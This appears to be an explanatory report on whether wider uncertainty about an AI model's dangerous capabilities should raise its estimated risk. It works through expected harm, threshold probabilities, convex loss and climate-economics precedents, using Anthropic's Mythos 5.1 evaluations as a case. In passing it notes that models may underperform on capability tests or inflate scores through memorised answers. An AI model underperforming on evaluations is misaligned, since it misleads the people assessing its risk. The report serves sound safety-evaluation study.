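# Should greater uncertainty about an AI system's capabilities raise its estimated risk?

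## What capability uncertainty is and what counts as risk

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could help people do great harm, such as making a pathogen or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. These tests produce estimates, often with wide error bars. The developer, and sometimes a regulator, then has to act on the estimate. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether a wide error bar is itself a reason to rate the model as more dangerous.

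A model's test results can fall below a capability threshold while the error bar reaches past it. Anthropic was in roughly this position in September 2026 with Claude Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, defines a threshold called CB-2. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. A lower threshold, CB-1, concerns significant help to people with basic technical training in making weapons that already exist. Anthropic found it hard to say "with full confidence" whether the model had crossed CB-1, and treated it as if it had.

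It isn't obvious whether the doubt about CB-2 should have raised estimates of the risk. People disagree partly about substance and partly because they use the same words to mean different things.

A *capability estimate* is a best guess of how well a system can do a task, with a range around it to show the uncertainty. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces an earlier Anthropic policy's definition of a threshold as a "prespecified level of AI capability" that, once reached, signals that risk has risen meaningfully and the safeguards need an upgrade. To *rule out* a capability is to have enough evidence to say that the model is below the threshold. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests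 are generally not good enough to rule out any given harmful capability.

A *loss function* assigns an amount of harm to each level of capability, which none of the terms above does. Harm might rise in a straight line as capability increases, or stay flat for a long way and then climb steeply. It need not jump at the threshold a company has set. The threshold can also be vague. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes industry thresholds for often leaving unclear whether they concern the model alone or the model together with its user and setting. The difference matters because an expert might get a model to automate an attack on a well-defended network where a novice with the same model would fail.

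### Three meanings of "risk"

*Expected harm* is the average amount of harm, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models expected harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attacks people attempt in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success, then subtracting the harm that would have happened without AI. In a hypothetical example, if criminals attempt a type of fraud 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected harm without AI is $20 million. A model that raises the success rate to 3% adds $10 million. The paper also scales the result by how the company releases the model. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and weights that anyone can download may count as more.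 The same capability estimate can therefore give different expected harms, depending on how the model is released.

The *probability of crossing a threshold* is the chance that the model's true ability is above the threshold. It is the quantity closest to what most developers' policies depend on. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that AI developers use capability as a proxy for risk, whereas older industries limit the likelihood of harm directly. US aviation rules, for example, allow at most one chance in a billion per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing. By contrast, a 5% chance that an AI model is above a capability threshold is not a 5% chance of catastrophe, because someone still has to use the ability and succeed.

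Company thresholds also measure different things. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to additional expected harm at severe scale, while OpenAI's refers to what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model can therefore exceed OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

The last of the three is a *verbal rating*, a word such as "low" or "critical" that a person or committee picks. Ziosi and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts verbal ratings, as well as tables of likelihood against impact and full probability distributions.

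A change in uncertainty can affect one measure of risk without affecting another. Suppose evaluators are certain that a model can complete 50 out of 100 hacking tasks, each task it can complete adds $1 million to yearly harm, and the threshold is 60 tasks. Expected harm is $50 million a year, and the probability that the model is over the threshold is zero. The evaluators then find that some of their data is corrupt, and they can say only that the true number is either 30 or 70, with equal odds. Expected harm is still $50 million, but the probability that the model is over the threshold is now one half.

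Expected harm can also rise while the probability of crossing the threshold stays the same. Suppose the evaluators give the model a 10% chance of being over the threshold, and assume that if it is over, it is only just over, at 62 tasks. They then realise that in that case it could be anywhere from 62 to 90, with every value equally likely. The probability of crossing is still 10%, but expected harm has gone up by $1.4 million. It would go up by more if the loss function were steeper at the top.

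Here, *risk estimate* means either expected harm or the probability of crossing a stated danger level, and the text specifies which. Ratings such as "low" don't track either number closely. Each rating covers a range, so the numbers can shift a good deal without changing the rating. A rating can also change before the numbers do. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty, although it believed its arguments probably still supported "very low".

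### Where the uncertainty comes from

The most familiar source of uncertainty is a shortage of test items. Anthropic combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one index number. For Mythos 5.1, with 46 results, the 95% interval around that number was 10.8 points wide. The older Mythos 5 had about twice as many results (97), but its interval was only about 15% narrower, at 9.2 points. Small panels of human judges also leave uncertainty. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help with a dangerous scenario as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while another gave it zero out of 4.

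Another source of uncertainty is incomplete elicitation. *Elicitation* is the effort that testers spend on getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools or further training. Ziosi and colleagues list common shortfalls, such as less computing power per answer than later users will have, fewer attempts and weaker tools. Even a trivial change can affect the result. In a test of building exploits for a browser component, Mythos 5.1 reached an average of 11.8 out of 16 milestones on a single uninterrupted attempt, and 12.6 when the software prompted it to continue after it had stopped early. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test shows and what a determined user could get from the same model.

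Even a perfect measurement of an AI system's abilities would leave uncertainty about how much real harm it could cause. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares two results from biology. In one study, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work. Someone who knew only the first result could easily overestimate what a novice would achieve in a laboratory. The potential for harm also depends on who uses the model. CSIS stresses that a state programme or an equipped laboratory already has the materials and skilled staff that a novice lacks, and the same model may supply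 the one thing such a group is missing.

Finally, people disagree about which model of the world is right. In their main cyber calculation, Anterola and colleagues assume that AI increases the number of attacks and, for some kinds of attack, the chance of success, but they hold the harm from each success fixed. Someone who thinks AI also makes each successful attack worse will get a higher estimate from the same test score. Uncertainty about which probabilities are right is called *ambiguity*, to distinguish it from uncertainty with known probabilities.

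These sources of uncertainty need different remedies. Adding test questions reduces sampling error but won't resolve uncertainty about how AI changes cybercrime. Some uncertainty also grows as AI becomes more capable. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents expert-based models of nine kinds of attack, and in almost all of them the spread of possible yearly harm widens as the assumed level of AI capability rises. No single factor in those models accounts for the spread.

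### Three events called "more uncertainty"

When a developer reports that it has become less certain, quite different things may have happened.

Greater uncertainty may mean that the range of plausible capability levels has widened around the same average, which statisticians call a *mean-preserving spread*. One of Anthropic's biology tests comes close to this. It measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past gene-synthesis companies' screening, and an automatic grader scores the designs. Anthropic warns that the grader may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not produce a working virus. The warning is grounds for trusting the score less, but it gives no clear reason to think the model is more or less capable than its score suggests.

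Evaluators may instead discover a one-sided error, which changes their best estimate of a capability as well as the range of uncertainty around it. If a model refused some of the questions and the grader counted each refusal as a failure, the score is too low. For this reason, Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on a version of the model without the usual safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed, though in the company's view not enough to affect its conclusions. A score can also be too high, for instance if the test questions leaked into the training data and the model in effect memorised the answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* holds that the correction is usually upward, on the grounds that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

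The remaining possibility is that an argument for a low estimate has become weaker. Models used to fail at research tasks that people could do, which was a simple reason to think they could not automate AI research. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of those tasks, so Anthropic no longer gives the tests much weight. It still rates the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, partly because the tests are no longer informative and partly because it sees early signs that research may be speeding up. Outside review can also weaken an argument. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the evaluation organisation METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low.

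A finding like METR's removes a reason for thinking the risk is low, but it is not evidence that the risk is high. The new estimate depends on what one would have believed without that reason. Suppose an evaluator is 80% confident in an argument that puts a model's ability at 40 on some scale, and thinks the ability is 65 if the argument fails. Her average estimate is 45, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10. A critic then persuades her to cut her confidence in the argument to 50%. The standard deviation rises to 12.5, and she might well say she has become more uncertain, but her average also rises, to 52.5. If her fallback estimate had been 30 instead of 65, the same loss of confidence would have lowered the average.

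People who disagree about whether more uncertainty means more risk may have different cases in mind, and both could be right about their own. Someone who says it obviously does may be thinking of a test that turned out to be too easy for the model, or a safety argument that failed. Someone who denies it may be thinking of a range of capability estimates that widened evenly in both directions.

### The estimate and the decision

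What to believe about a model and what to do about it are separate questions. Ziosi and colleagues, following the international standards for risk management, treat them as separate stages. Risk analysis estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. Risk evaluation then compares that estimate with criteria the organisation chose beforehand. The decision about release comes after both.

Anthropic kept its judgement that Mythos 5.1 was below the CB-2 threshold, but it restricted access to the model's abilities in sensitive biology more tightly than it had for weaker models. A developer can consistently take more precautions without changing its estimate. Someone might likewise leave early for the airport without expecting worse traffic, because missing the flight would be worse than spending an hour in the departure lounge.

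Confusing the two stages can lead to double counting. If an evaluator raises an estimate to be on the safe side, and a manager who doesn't know this adds a safety margin, the company has applied the same caution twice. Outsiders will also find it hard to tell what either of them believed.

### A running example

This report uses the same imaginary model as a numerical example throughout. The model's true ability at some dangerous task is a score on an open-ended scale. Nobody observes this score directly, and the evaluators' beliefs about it form a normal distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with a best guess of 50. The model is dangerous if its true score is 70 or higher.

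The curve has a narrow version, with a standard deviation of 10, and a wide version, with a standard deviation of 20. About two thirds of the probability in a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of the middle, so the evaluators think it about two-thirds likely that the true score is between 40 and 60 in the narrow version, or between 30 and 70 in the wide one. The danger line is two standard deviations above the best guess on the narrow curve but only one on the wide curve. Both curves have an average of 50, so going from narrow to wide is a mean-preserving spread.

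The example leaves the loss function open because people who accept all its numbers can still disagree about how much harm to expect at a score of 60 or 90. The bell curve is a simplification. Anthropic's interval for Mythos 5.1's index score extends 7 points above the score and a little under 4 points below it, and a symmetrical curve would not capture that skew towards higher ability.

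## The case that more uncertainty means more risk

Greater uncertainty about a model's capabilities raises its average harm if harm grows faster and faster as capability increases. In that case, scoring 10 points above the best guess adds more harm than scoring 10 points below it removes. A wider range of plausible scores makes both deviations larger, so average harm rises even if the best guess stays the same.

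The argument assumes that the loss function is convex in capability and that the extra uncertainty is a mean-preserving spread. If both assumptions hold, the conclusion about expected harm follows mathematically, even for an evaluator who is neither pessimistic nor averse to uncertainty. Whether real harm is convex in capability is an empirical question.

### Jensen's inequality

Suppose harm multiplies by e (about 2.7) for every 10 points on the capability scale, so that a model with a score of x causes e^(x/10) units of harm. A model that certainly scores 50 causes 148 units. If the score is instead equally likely to be 40 or 60, the model causes either 55 or 403 units, for an expected harm of 229. The average score is still 50, but expected harm is more than 50% higher.

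The general rule is Jensen's inequality, which dates from 1906. In words, if the loss function is convex, the average loss over a range of possible scores is at least as large as the loss at the average score. In symbols, with X for the uncertain score, L for the loss function and E for "the average of":

E[L(X)] ≥ L(E[X])

This is because a straight line joining two points on a convex curve lies on or above the curve between them. The line's midpoint is the average of the two losses, and the point on the curve directly below is the loss at the average score, so the average loss is at least as high. If the loss function is a straight line, the two are equal, which is why expected harm stayed at $50 million in the earlier hacking example when a known score of 50 tasks became an even chance of 30 or 70.

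Jensen's inequality compares an uncertain estimate with a certain one, but evaluators are never certain about a system's capabilities. They need a way to compare a wide range of possible capabilities with a narrower one.

### What makes one range wider than another

In *Increasing Risk*, the economists Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) compared four definitions of when one uncertain quantity is more variable than another with the same average. The more variable quantity could be the other plus random noise that averages zero whatever the other's value. It could be the one that every risk-averse person likes less. It could be the result of moving probability from the centre of the other's distribution to both tails without changing the average, which they called a mean-preserving spread. Or it could be the one with the larger variance. They proved that the first three definitions give the same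 ranking and that variance gives a different one.

Rothschild and Stiglitz stated their result for risk-averse investors, who want high outcomes but value each extra dollar a little less than the last. Measuring harm instead of benefit reverses the sign, so their result becomes one about convex loss. Let X and Y be two uncertain scores with the same average. Then E[L(Y)] ≥ E[L(X)] for every convex loss function L if and only if a series of mean-preserving spreads can turn X into Y, either exactly or as closely as one likes.

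The "if" half makes the case for "yes" so strong because an evaluator needs to know only that the loss function is convex to conclude that any spread will leave expected harm the same or higher. The "only if" half limits the claim. If a change in beliefs keeps the average fixed but isn't a spread, expected harm falls under at least one convex loss function.

To see why, suppose a loss function counts no harm up to some threshold score, then one unit for each point above it. Expected loss is then the average overshoot past the threshold. Any convex loss function can be approximated, as closely as one likes, by adding a straight line to a collection of these ramps, each starting at a different score. The straight line adds the same expected loss for X and Y because their averages are equal. So Y gives at least as much expected loss as X under every convex function exactly when it gives at least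 as much average overshoot past every threshold. Rothschild and Stiglitz's formal condition, which compares areas under the two cumulative probability curves, is equivalent. Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997), in *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, later found an error in one step of the proof, repaired it and showed that all the conclusions stand.

Evaluators usually report a standard deviation or an interval, but a larger one doesn't guarantee more expected harm unless the wider distribution is a mean-preserving spread of the narrower one. Suppose one group of evaluators thinks a model's score is equally likely to be 40 or 60. Another group is 98% sure that it is 50, but allows a 1% chance of 0 and a 1% chance of 100. Both averages are 50, and the first group has the larger standard deviation, 10 against about 7. But if harm begins at a score of 70 and rises by one unit per point, the first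 group expects no harm and the second expects 0.3 units.

In the running example, the wide bell curve is a mean-preserving spread of the narrow one, because it results from adding independent noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 17.3. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved their theorem only for quantities that stay within fixed limits, and a bell curve has no such limits. The same result still holds here, because it follows directly from applying Jensen's inequality to the added noise.

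### How large the effect is

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The table shows how expected harm changes in the running example when the standard deviation doubles from 10 to 20 and the best guess stays at 50. The units differ from row to row, so only the last column is comparable across rows.

| Loss function | Expected harm, narrow curve | Expected harm, wide curve | Ratio |
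|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the score | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Square of the score | 2,600 | 2,900 | 1.1 |
| Doubles every 10 points | 41 | 84 | 2.1 |
| Multiplies by e every 10 points | 245 | 1,097 | 4.5 |
| Multiplies by 10 every 10 points | 1.4 million | 4.0 billion | about 2,800 |

All but the first of these functions are convex, and the effect of uncertainty on expected harm under them ranges from minor to dominant. When harm is the square of the score, expected harm is 50² (2,500) plus the square of the standard deviation, so uncertainty adds 100 units on the narrow curve and 400 on the wide one. Someone who accepted the theorem and this loss function would be right to conclude that uncertainty raises expected harm, but by too little to deserve much attention.

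If harm multiplies by e every 10 points, expected harm is e^(5 + σ²/200), where σ is the standard deviation. Expected harm on the narrow curve is the same as for a model certain to score 55, and on the wide curve it is the same as for a model certain to score 70, which is the danger line. Doubling the standard deviation therefore raises expected harm as much as finding out that the model is 15 points better.

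Widening the curve also shifts the expected harm toward higher, less likely scores. On the narrow curve, half of the expected harm comes from scores above 60, which have a probability of about 16%. On the wide curve, half comes from scores above 90, which have a probability of 2.3%. In the steepest row of the table, half of the wide curve's expected harm comes from scores above 142, to which the evaluators give a probability of about two in a million. In that case, the result depends almost entirely on whether a bell curve correctly describes scores that nobody expects to see.

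### The chance of crossing a threshold

Greater uncertainty also raises the probability that the model is over the danger line. In the running example, the chance of exceeding 70 rises from 2.3% on the narrow curve to 15.9% on the wide one, about sevenfold. This argument rests on a different premise from the one about convex loss.

The probability of crossing equals the expected value of a loss function that is zero below 70 and one from 70 upwards. This step function isn't convex. For example, scores of 65 and 85 have losses of zero and one, which average one half, but the loss at their midpoint, 75, is one. The loss at the average score exceeds the average loss, which is the reverse of Jensen's inequality for convex functions. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that for any smooth function that is neither convex nor concave, some spreads raise the average and others lower it. The same is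 true of a step function.

The risk rises here because the best guess, 50, is below the line at 70. Widening a bell curve moves probability away from the middle, so more of it ends up above 70. If the best guess were above the line, the same widening would lower the chance of crossing it. The increase is also limited, because a bell curve centred below the line never has more than half its probability above it. At a standard deviation of 40, the chance is 31%. The relative change is largest when the starting chance is tiny. For example, raising the standard deviation from 5 to 10 increases the probability from 0.003% to 2.3%.

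In the disputes that matter to developers, the best guess will usually be below the threshold. A developer that thought its model was above it would already have to apply the stronger safeguards under its own policy, and would have little reason to argue about the uncertainty. For example, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was probably below the CB-2 threshold, with some uncertainty. In such cases the threshold argument is in one way the more robust of the two, because it requires no assumption about how quickly harm grows. But it gives only the probability that a model is above the threshold, so a model at 71 counts the same as a model at 140.

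### The precedent in climate economics

Climate researchers had this argument years before AI developers did. In *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) responded to people who cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cutting emissions. They analysed uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. They modelled it with a skewed distribution that has a long upper tail, then widened the standard deviation from 0.5°C to 2.5°C while holding the average at their best estimate of 3°C.

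The chance of more than 5°C of warming rose from 0.06% to 14.5%, and the chance of less than 2°C rose from 0.9% to 42.5%. The team argues that the bad outcomes outweigh the good ones, though it admits that nearly even odds of a mild outcome look comforting and might seem to justify the gamble. Economic models of climate change share the assumption that damage is convex, meaning each further degree does more damage than the last. When the team let damage grow as the square of warming, average damage rose from 9.27 units to 14.83.

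In the climate exercise, widening the uncertainty fivefold multiplied the chance of passing 5°C by nearly 250 but raised expected damage by 60%. Anyone who applies the climate precedent to AI should say whether they mean the chance of passing a threshold or the expected damage.

Lewandowsky and colleagues hold the average fixed rather than the most likely value, because the two differ in a skewed distribution. Stretching the upper tail while holding the most likely value fixed raises the average, so the result mixes a change in uncertainty with a change in the estimate. The same problem arises with capability estimates when an evaluator's "best guess" is the single most likely score and most of the uncertainty is about how much higher the true score could be. Expected harm then rises with uncertainty even if harm increases only linearly with capability.

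Their flooding example comes close to addressing how large a safety buffer should be. Suppose the sea will rise by 0.5 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.36 metres. To keep floods as rare as they are now, engineers would have to raise the dikes by about 1 metre, twice the expected rise. The team is right that this result doesn't require assuming convex economic damage, but in their statistical model the frequency of floods grows exponentially with sea level, which is also a convex relationship. This is the same calculation that made a best guess of 50 with a wide curve equivalent to a certain 70.

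They also extend the argument to disagreement among experts, but this doesn't show that more disagreement makes passing a warming limit more likely. Each expert gives a probability that warming will pass some limit. They correctly find that if the average of these probabilities stays at 20% while the disagreement increases, very high probabilities become more common. But someone who gives every expert equal weight still ends up with a 20% chance of passing the limit, however much the experts disagree. If greater disagreement should worry that person more, it must be for some reason other than the probability of passing the limit.

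Lewandowsky and colleagues end with the optimistic claim that any research that reduces the uncertainty will also reduce expected damage. This holds only if the research leaves the best estimate unchanged, and good research often changes it. Suppose that evaluators with the wide curve run a better test that will cut their standard deviation to 10. Before they see the result, they should expect the new best estimate to be around 50, with a standard deviation of 17.3. If harm multiplies by e every 10 points, there is about an 81% chance that the new best estimate will be below 65, in which case expected harm will fall. If it is above 65, expected harm will rise, sometimes by a lot, and on average the rises exactly offset the falls. Evaluators therefore can't expect in advance that testing will lower their estimate of harm, and testing can help only by letting people find out which case they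 are in and act on it.

### The dismal theorem

All these calculations assume that people know how wide their uncertainty is. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) examined what happens when they don't. His result, which he called the dismal theorem, is close to the most extreme form of the case for "yes".

Weitzman measures what is at stake by how much people today would give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the distant future. The poorer people are in that future, the more the extra unit is worth to them. He sets today's consumption at 1 and writes Y for the natural logarithm of future consumption, after climate damage. Under a standard assumption about risk aversion, the extra unit is worth e^(−ηY), where η measures how strongly people dislike gambling with their consumption. He takes 2 as a plausible value for η.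 The extra unit's worth therefore grows exponentially as Y falls, as in the earlier exponential loss function, except that here disaster lies at low values instead of high ones.

If Y follows a bell curve with known average μ and standard deviation s, the expected worth of the extra unit is finite and proportional to e^(−ημ + η²s²/2). Even here, more uncertainty about Y, meaning a larger s, raises the expected worth.

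Next, suppose that people don't know s and have to infer it from a limited number of observations. Then s might be much larger than they estimate. Averaging over all the values that s might have turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution. The two look almost alike near the centre, but their tails differ. The probability of an extreme outcome shrinks faster than exponentially with its distance from the centre on a bell curve, but only as a power of that distance on a Student-t, for instance as one over its cube. Statisticians call this slower decline a *fat tail*.

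Further into the tail, the value of the extra unit grows exponentially, while the probability shrinks only as a power law. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power-law decline, so the most extreme outcomes dominate the average and make it infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but the average remains infinite with any finite amount of data.

Weitzman keeps the expectation finite by setting a floor under consumption, a level below which civilisation dies. The floor depends on how much consumption people would give up for a small reduction in the risk of that outcome. The more they would give up, the lower the floor. The dismal theorem states that as the consumption they would give up rises without limit, so does the expectation, however much data there is.

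The amount people should give up to avoid a catastrophe depends heavily on the price parameter, which is hard to estimate. Weitzman calculates that if the parameter is 1,000 times yearly consumption, people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that would end life on Earth. If the parameter is 100, which is roughly what studies of individual deaths suggest, the same formula gives 33%. He thinks the parameter can be estimated to within a factor of ten at best.

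The step from a bell curve to a fat tail also applies outside climate. In the running example, evaluators know that the standard deviation is 10 or 20, but real evaluators would have to infer it, often from a few tests. If their beliefs about the score then follow a Student-t distribution, and harm keeps multiplying by e every 10 points without limit, expected harm is infinite whether their best guess is 5 or 50. If harm is instead proportional to the square of the score, expected harm is finite unless the tail is extremely fat.

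Economists often explain people's dislike of unknown probabilities, or ambiguity, by adding a separate preference to their theory. Weitzman suggests that this addition may be unnecessary for open-ended catastrophes, because doubt about the probabilities already fattens the tail and so raises expected loss. He lists runaway computer systems, asteroids and pandemics among the other dangers to which his theorem might apply, though his intuition in 2009 was that none of them was nearly as critical as climate change.

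### The reply to the dismal theorem

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, the climate economist Nordhaus (2009) accepted the theorem's mathematics but replied that it holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010) set out the objections more fully in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. He explains that, besides a fat tail, the theorem requires the value of an extra unit of consumption to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and to grow fast enough to outweigh the falling probability of such extreme outcomes.

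In his simplified version, the probability density of consumption c near zero is proportional to c^k, so a small k means a fat tail. The expected worth of an extra unit of consumption is finite if risk aversion, α (the same quantity as η), is less than 1 + k. To check whether this condition holds in practice, Nordhaus collected data on falls in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated k at about 4.2 for economic disasters in general and about 2.4 for the very worst. With k at 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4 for the expectation to be infinite, which is more than economists normally observe.

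This evidence weakens the theorem less than it might appear. Nordhaus assumes a fat-tailed distribution for consumption, while Weitzman assumes one for the logarithm of consumption, which makes total ruin far more likely. Nordhaus notes this difference himself. The theorem is also about events that are missing from the record. The national slumps since 1950 all happened while the rest of the world still functioned, so they are a poor guide to the collapse of everything at once.

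A different objection is that the theorem's loss function treats ruin as infinitely bad. Nordhaus points out that, under the theorem's assumptions, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that would destroy humanity even if the chance of impact were one in 10^20, or one in a number written as 1 followed by a million zeros. Nobody would pay that much to remove so small a risk. Societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much, so they must regard ruin as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. If the loss has a limit, the expected loss is finite.

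It also disappears if the uncertain quantity has a limit. Nordhaus uses 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to derive an upper bound on climate sensitivity, and suggests cutting the distribution off at around 12°C. He also observes that the theorem doesn't include policy. If no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, they count equally against every option and don't affect the choice between them.

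Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered the original version of these criticisms. He agrees that expected losses aren't really infinite. Capping the loss, cutting off the tail or assuming a thinner one makes them finite, but they are still large, and their size depends on exactly where one puts the cap or makes the cut. Since little evidence bears on that choice, he thinks economists should show how much their results change with it, instead of reporting one version as if it were firm. Nordhaus's position in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) is not so far from Weitzman's. He concludes that extreme events need careful analysis and that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

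### When the worst outcome is finite

The harm an AI system could do may be very large, but it is finite, so on an open-ended capability scale the loss function must level off somewhere. A function that rises and then levels off can't be convex everywhere, so Rothschild and Stiglitz's theorem no longer applies to every possible spread. How strong the case for "yes" remains depends on where the loss function levels off relative to the range of capabilities the evaluators consider plausible.

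Suppose that in the running example, harm multiplies by e every 10 points up to some score and stays constant above it. Doubling the standard deviation multiplies expected harm by 4.5 if there is no limit, by 3.7 if harm levels off at 100, by 2.2 if it levels off at 80, and by 1.5 if it levels off at 70. The effect is smaller when harm levels off at a lower score, but greater uncertainty still raises expected harm because most of the evaluators' probability is on scores where harm is accelerating.

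Unlikely outcomes still account for much of the expected harm. Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, estimates that half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change comes from outcomes in the range that climate scientists label "extremely unlikely", with a probability of 5% or less. In the running example, with the wide curve and harm that levels off at 100, the top 5% of scores account for about 56% of expected harm. Nordhaus calls this middle ground *weak tail dominance*, where extreme outcomes strongly affect the estimate, but the estimate converges as one includes increasingly remote outcomes. In such a case, an evaluator who reports only a best guess and a two-thirds range leaves out most of what determines expected harm.

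The estimate also still depends on the cut-off, the point where harm levels off. With the narrow bell curve, expected harm is about 245 units whether the cut-off is 100 or 120. If a fat-tailed Student-t with the same centre and scale replaces the bell curve (with three degrees of freedom, roughly what four test results would justify), expected harm is about 580 units with a cut-off of 100 and about 1,170 with a cut-off of 120. Moving the cut-off by 20 points doubles the estimate, even though the evaluators give less than a 1% chance that this region matters. Tests on a model that probably scores 50 give them almost no evidence about where the cut-off should be.

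## The case that uncertainty has no fixed direction

Most calculations that support "yes" start from a best guess well below the danger line and keep the average fixed while the range widens. If either condition fails, greater uncertainty can lower the estimated risk. People who think uncertainty has no fixed direction accept Jensen's inequality and the Rothschild-Stiglitz theorem, but argue that a developer who says only "we have become less certain" hasn't given enough information to tell whether the risk rose or fell. That depends on where the best guess lies, what the evaluators believed before the test, what stayed fixed as the range widened, and how much doubt the stated probability already includes.

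### Where the best guess lies

Widening a bell curve lowers the chance of exceeding the danger line when the best guess is above it. If the best guess in the running example is 80 instead of 50, doubling the standard deviation from 10 to 20 cuts the chance of exceeding 70 from 84% to 69%.

Greater uncertainty can also lower expected harm if harm levels off. The table assumes that harm grows by a factor of e for every 10 points up to 70 and stays constant above that, as it might if a model at 70 could already give an attacker everything they need.

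| Best guess | Chance of exceeding 70, narrow curve | Chance of exceeding 70, wide curve | Expected harm, narrow curve | Expected harm, wide curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 231 | 348 |
| 60 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 507 | 537 |
| 70 | 50% | 50% | 835 | 733 |
| 80 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 1,034 | 895 |
| 90 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 1,090 | 1,003 |

Widening the curve lowers the chance that the model is over the line only when the best guess is above 70, but it lowers expected harm whenever the best guess is above about 62. Between 62 and 70, widening the curve therefore makes the model more likely to be over the line while reducing expected harm.

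When a developer has two capability thresholds, like Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, greater uncertainty about a single measure can make a system less likely to be over the lower threshold and more likely to be over the higher one. If the best guess is 50 and the thresholds are at 40 and 70, doubling the standard deviation from 10 to 20 cuts the chance of being over the lower threshold from 84% to 69% and raises the chance of being over the higher one from 2.3% to 15.9%.

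People who answer "yes" can reply that these cases rarely matter, because most disputes concern models whose estimated capability is below the threshold. When the estimate is above it, the stronger safeguards are needed whether the chance of crossing is 69% or 84%. This is a good reply about the chance of crossing a single threshold. It is weaker for expected harm, which greater uncertainty can lower even when the estimate is below the threshold. How much weaker depends on whether real harm levels off near the scores in dispute.

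### Noisy tests deserve less weight

The curves so far describe what evaluators believe after considering everything they know. A test result is only part of what they know, and a noisy one should change their beliefs less than a precise one.

Suppose that before testing a model, the evaluators' beliefs follow the narrow curve, with a best guess of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Statisticians call this starting belief a *prior*. The test then gives a reading y, with a normally distributed error that averages zero. The new best guess is a weighted average of the reading and the old best guess:

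new best guess = λy + (1 − λ) × 50, where λ = 10² / (10² + error²)

The reading gets 80% of the weight if the standard deviation of the error is 5, and 20% if it is 20. This pull towards the starting belief is called *shrinkage*. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to machine-learning methods that researchers run several times. The more a method's results vary between runs, the more the formula pulls its score towards the average for all methods.

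The next table shows what happens after a high or a low reading. The last column assumes that harm multiplies by e every 10 points without limit, which favours the answer "yes".

| Reading | Test error | New best guess | New standard deviation | Chance of exceeding 70 | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 50 | 10 | 2.3% | 245 |
| 80 | 5 | 74 | 4.5 | 81% | 1,808 |
| 80 | 20 | 56 | 8.9 | 6% | 403 |
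| 30 | 5 | 34 | 4.5 | practically zero | 33 |
| 30 | 20 | 46 | 8.9 | 0.4% | 148 |

After a reading of 80, the noisier test doubles the standard deviation of the evaluators' estimate but gives less than a quarter of the expected harm, even though the loss function is convex everywhere. The theorem doesn't apply because the extra noise also changes the average. After a reading of 30, the noisier test gives a higher expected harm. Noise pulls every result back towards what the evaluators believed beforehand, so it makes high readings less alarming and low readings less reassuring.

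*Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a well-known argument of this kind about donations. It points out that most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate used a formula that in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66, so a beer with three five-star reviews would score 3.97 and a beer with 100 of them would score 4.88.

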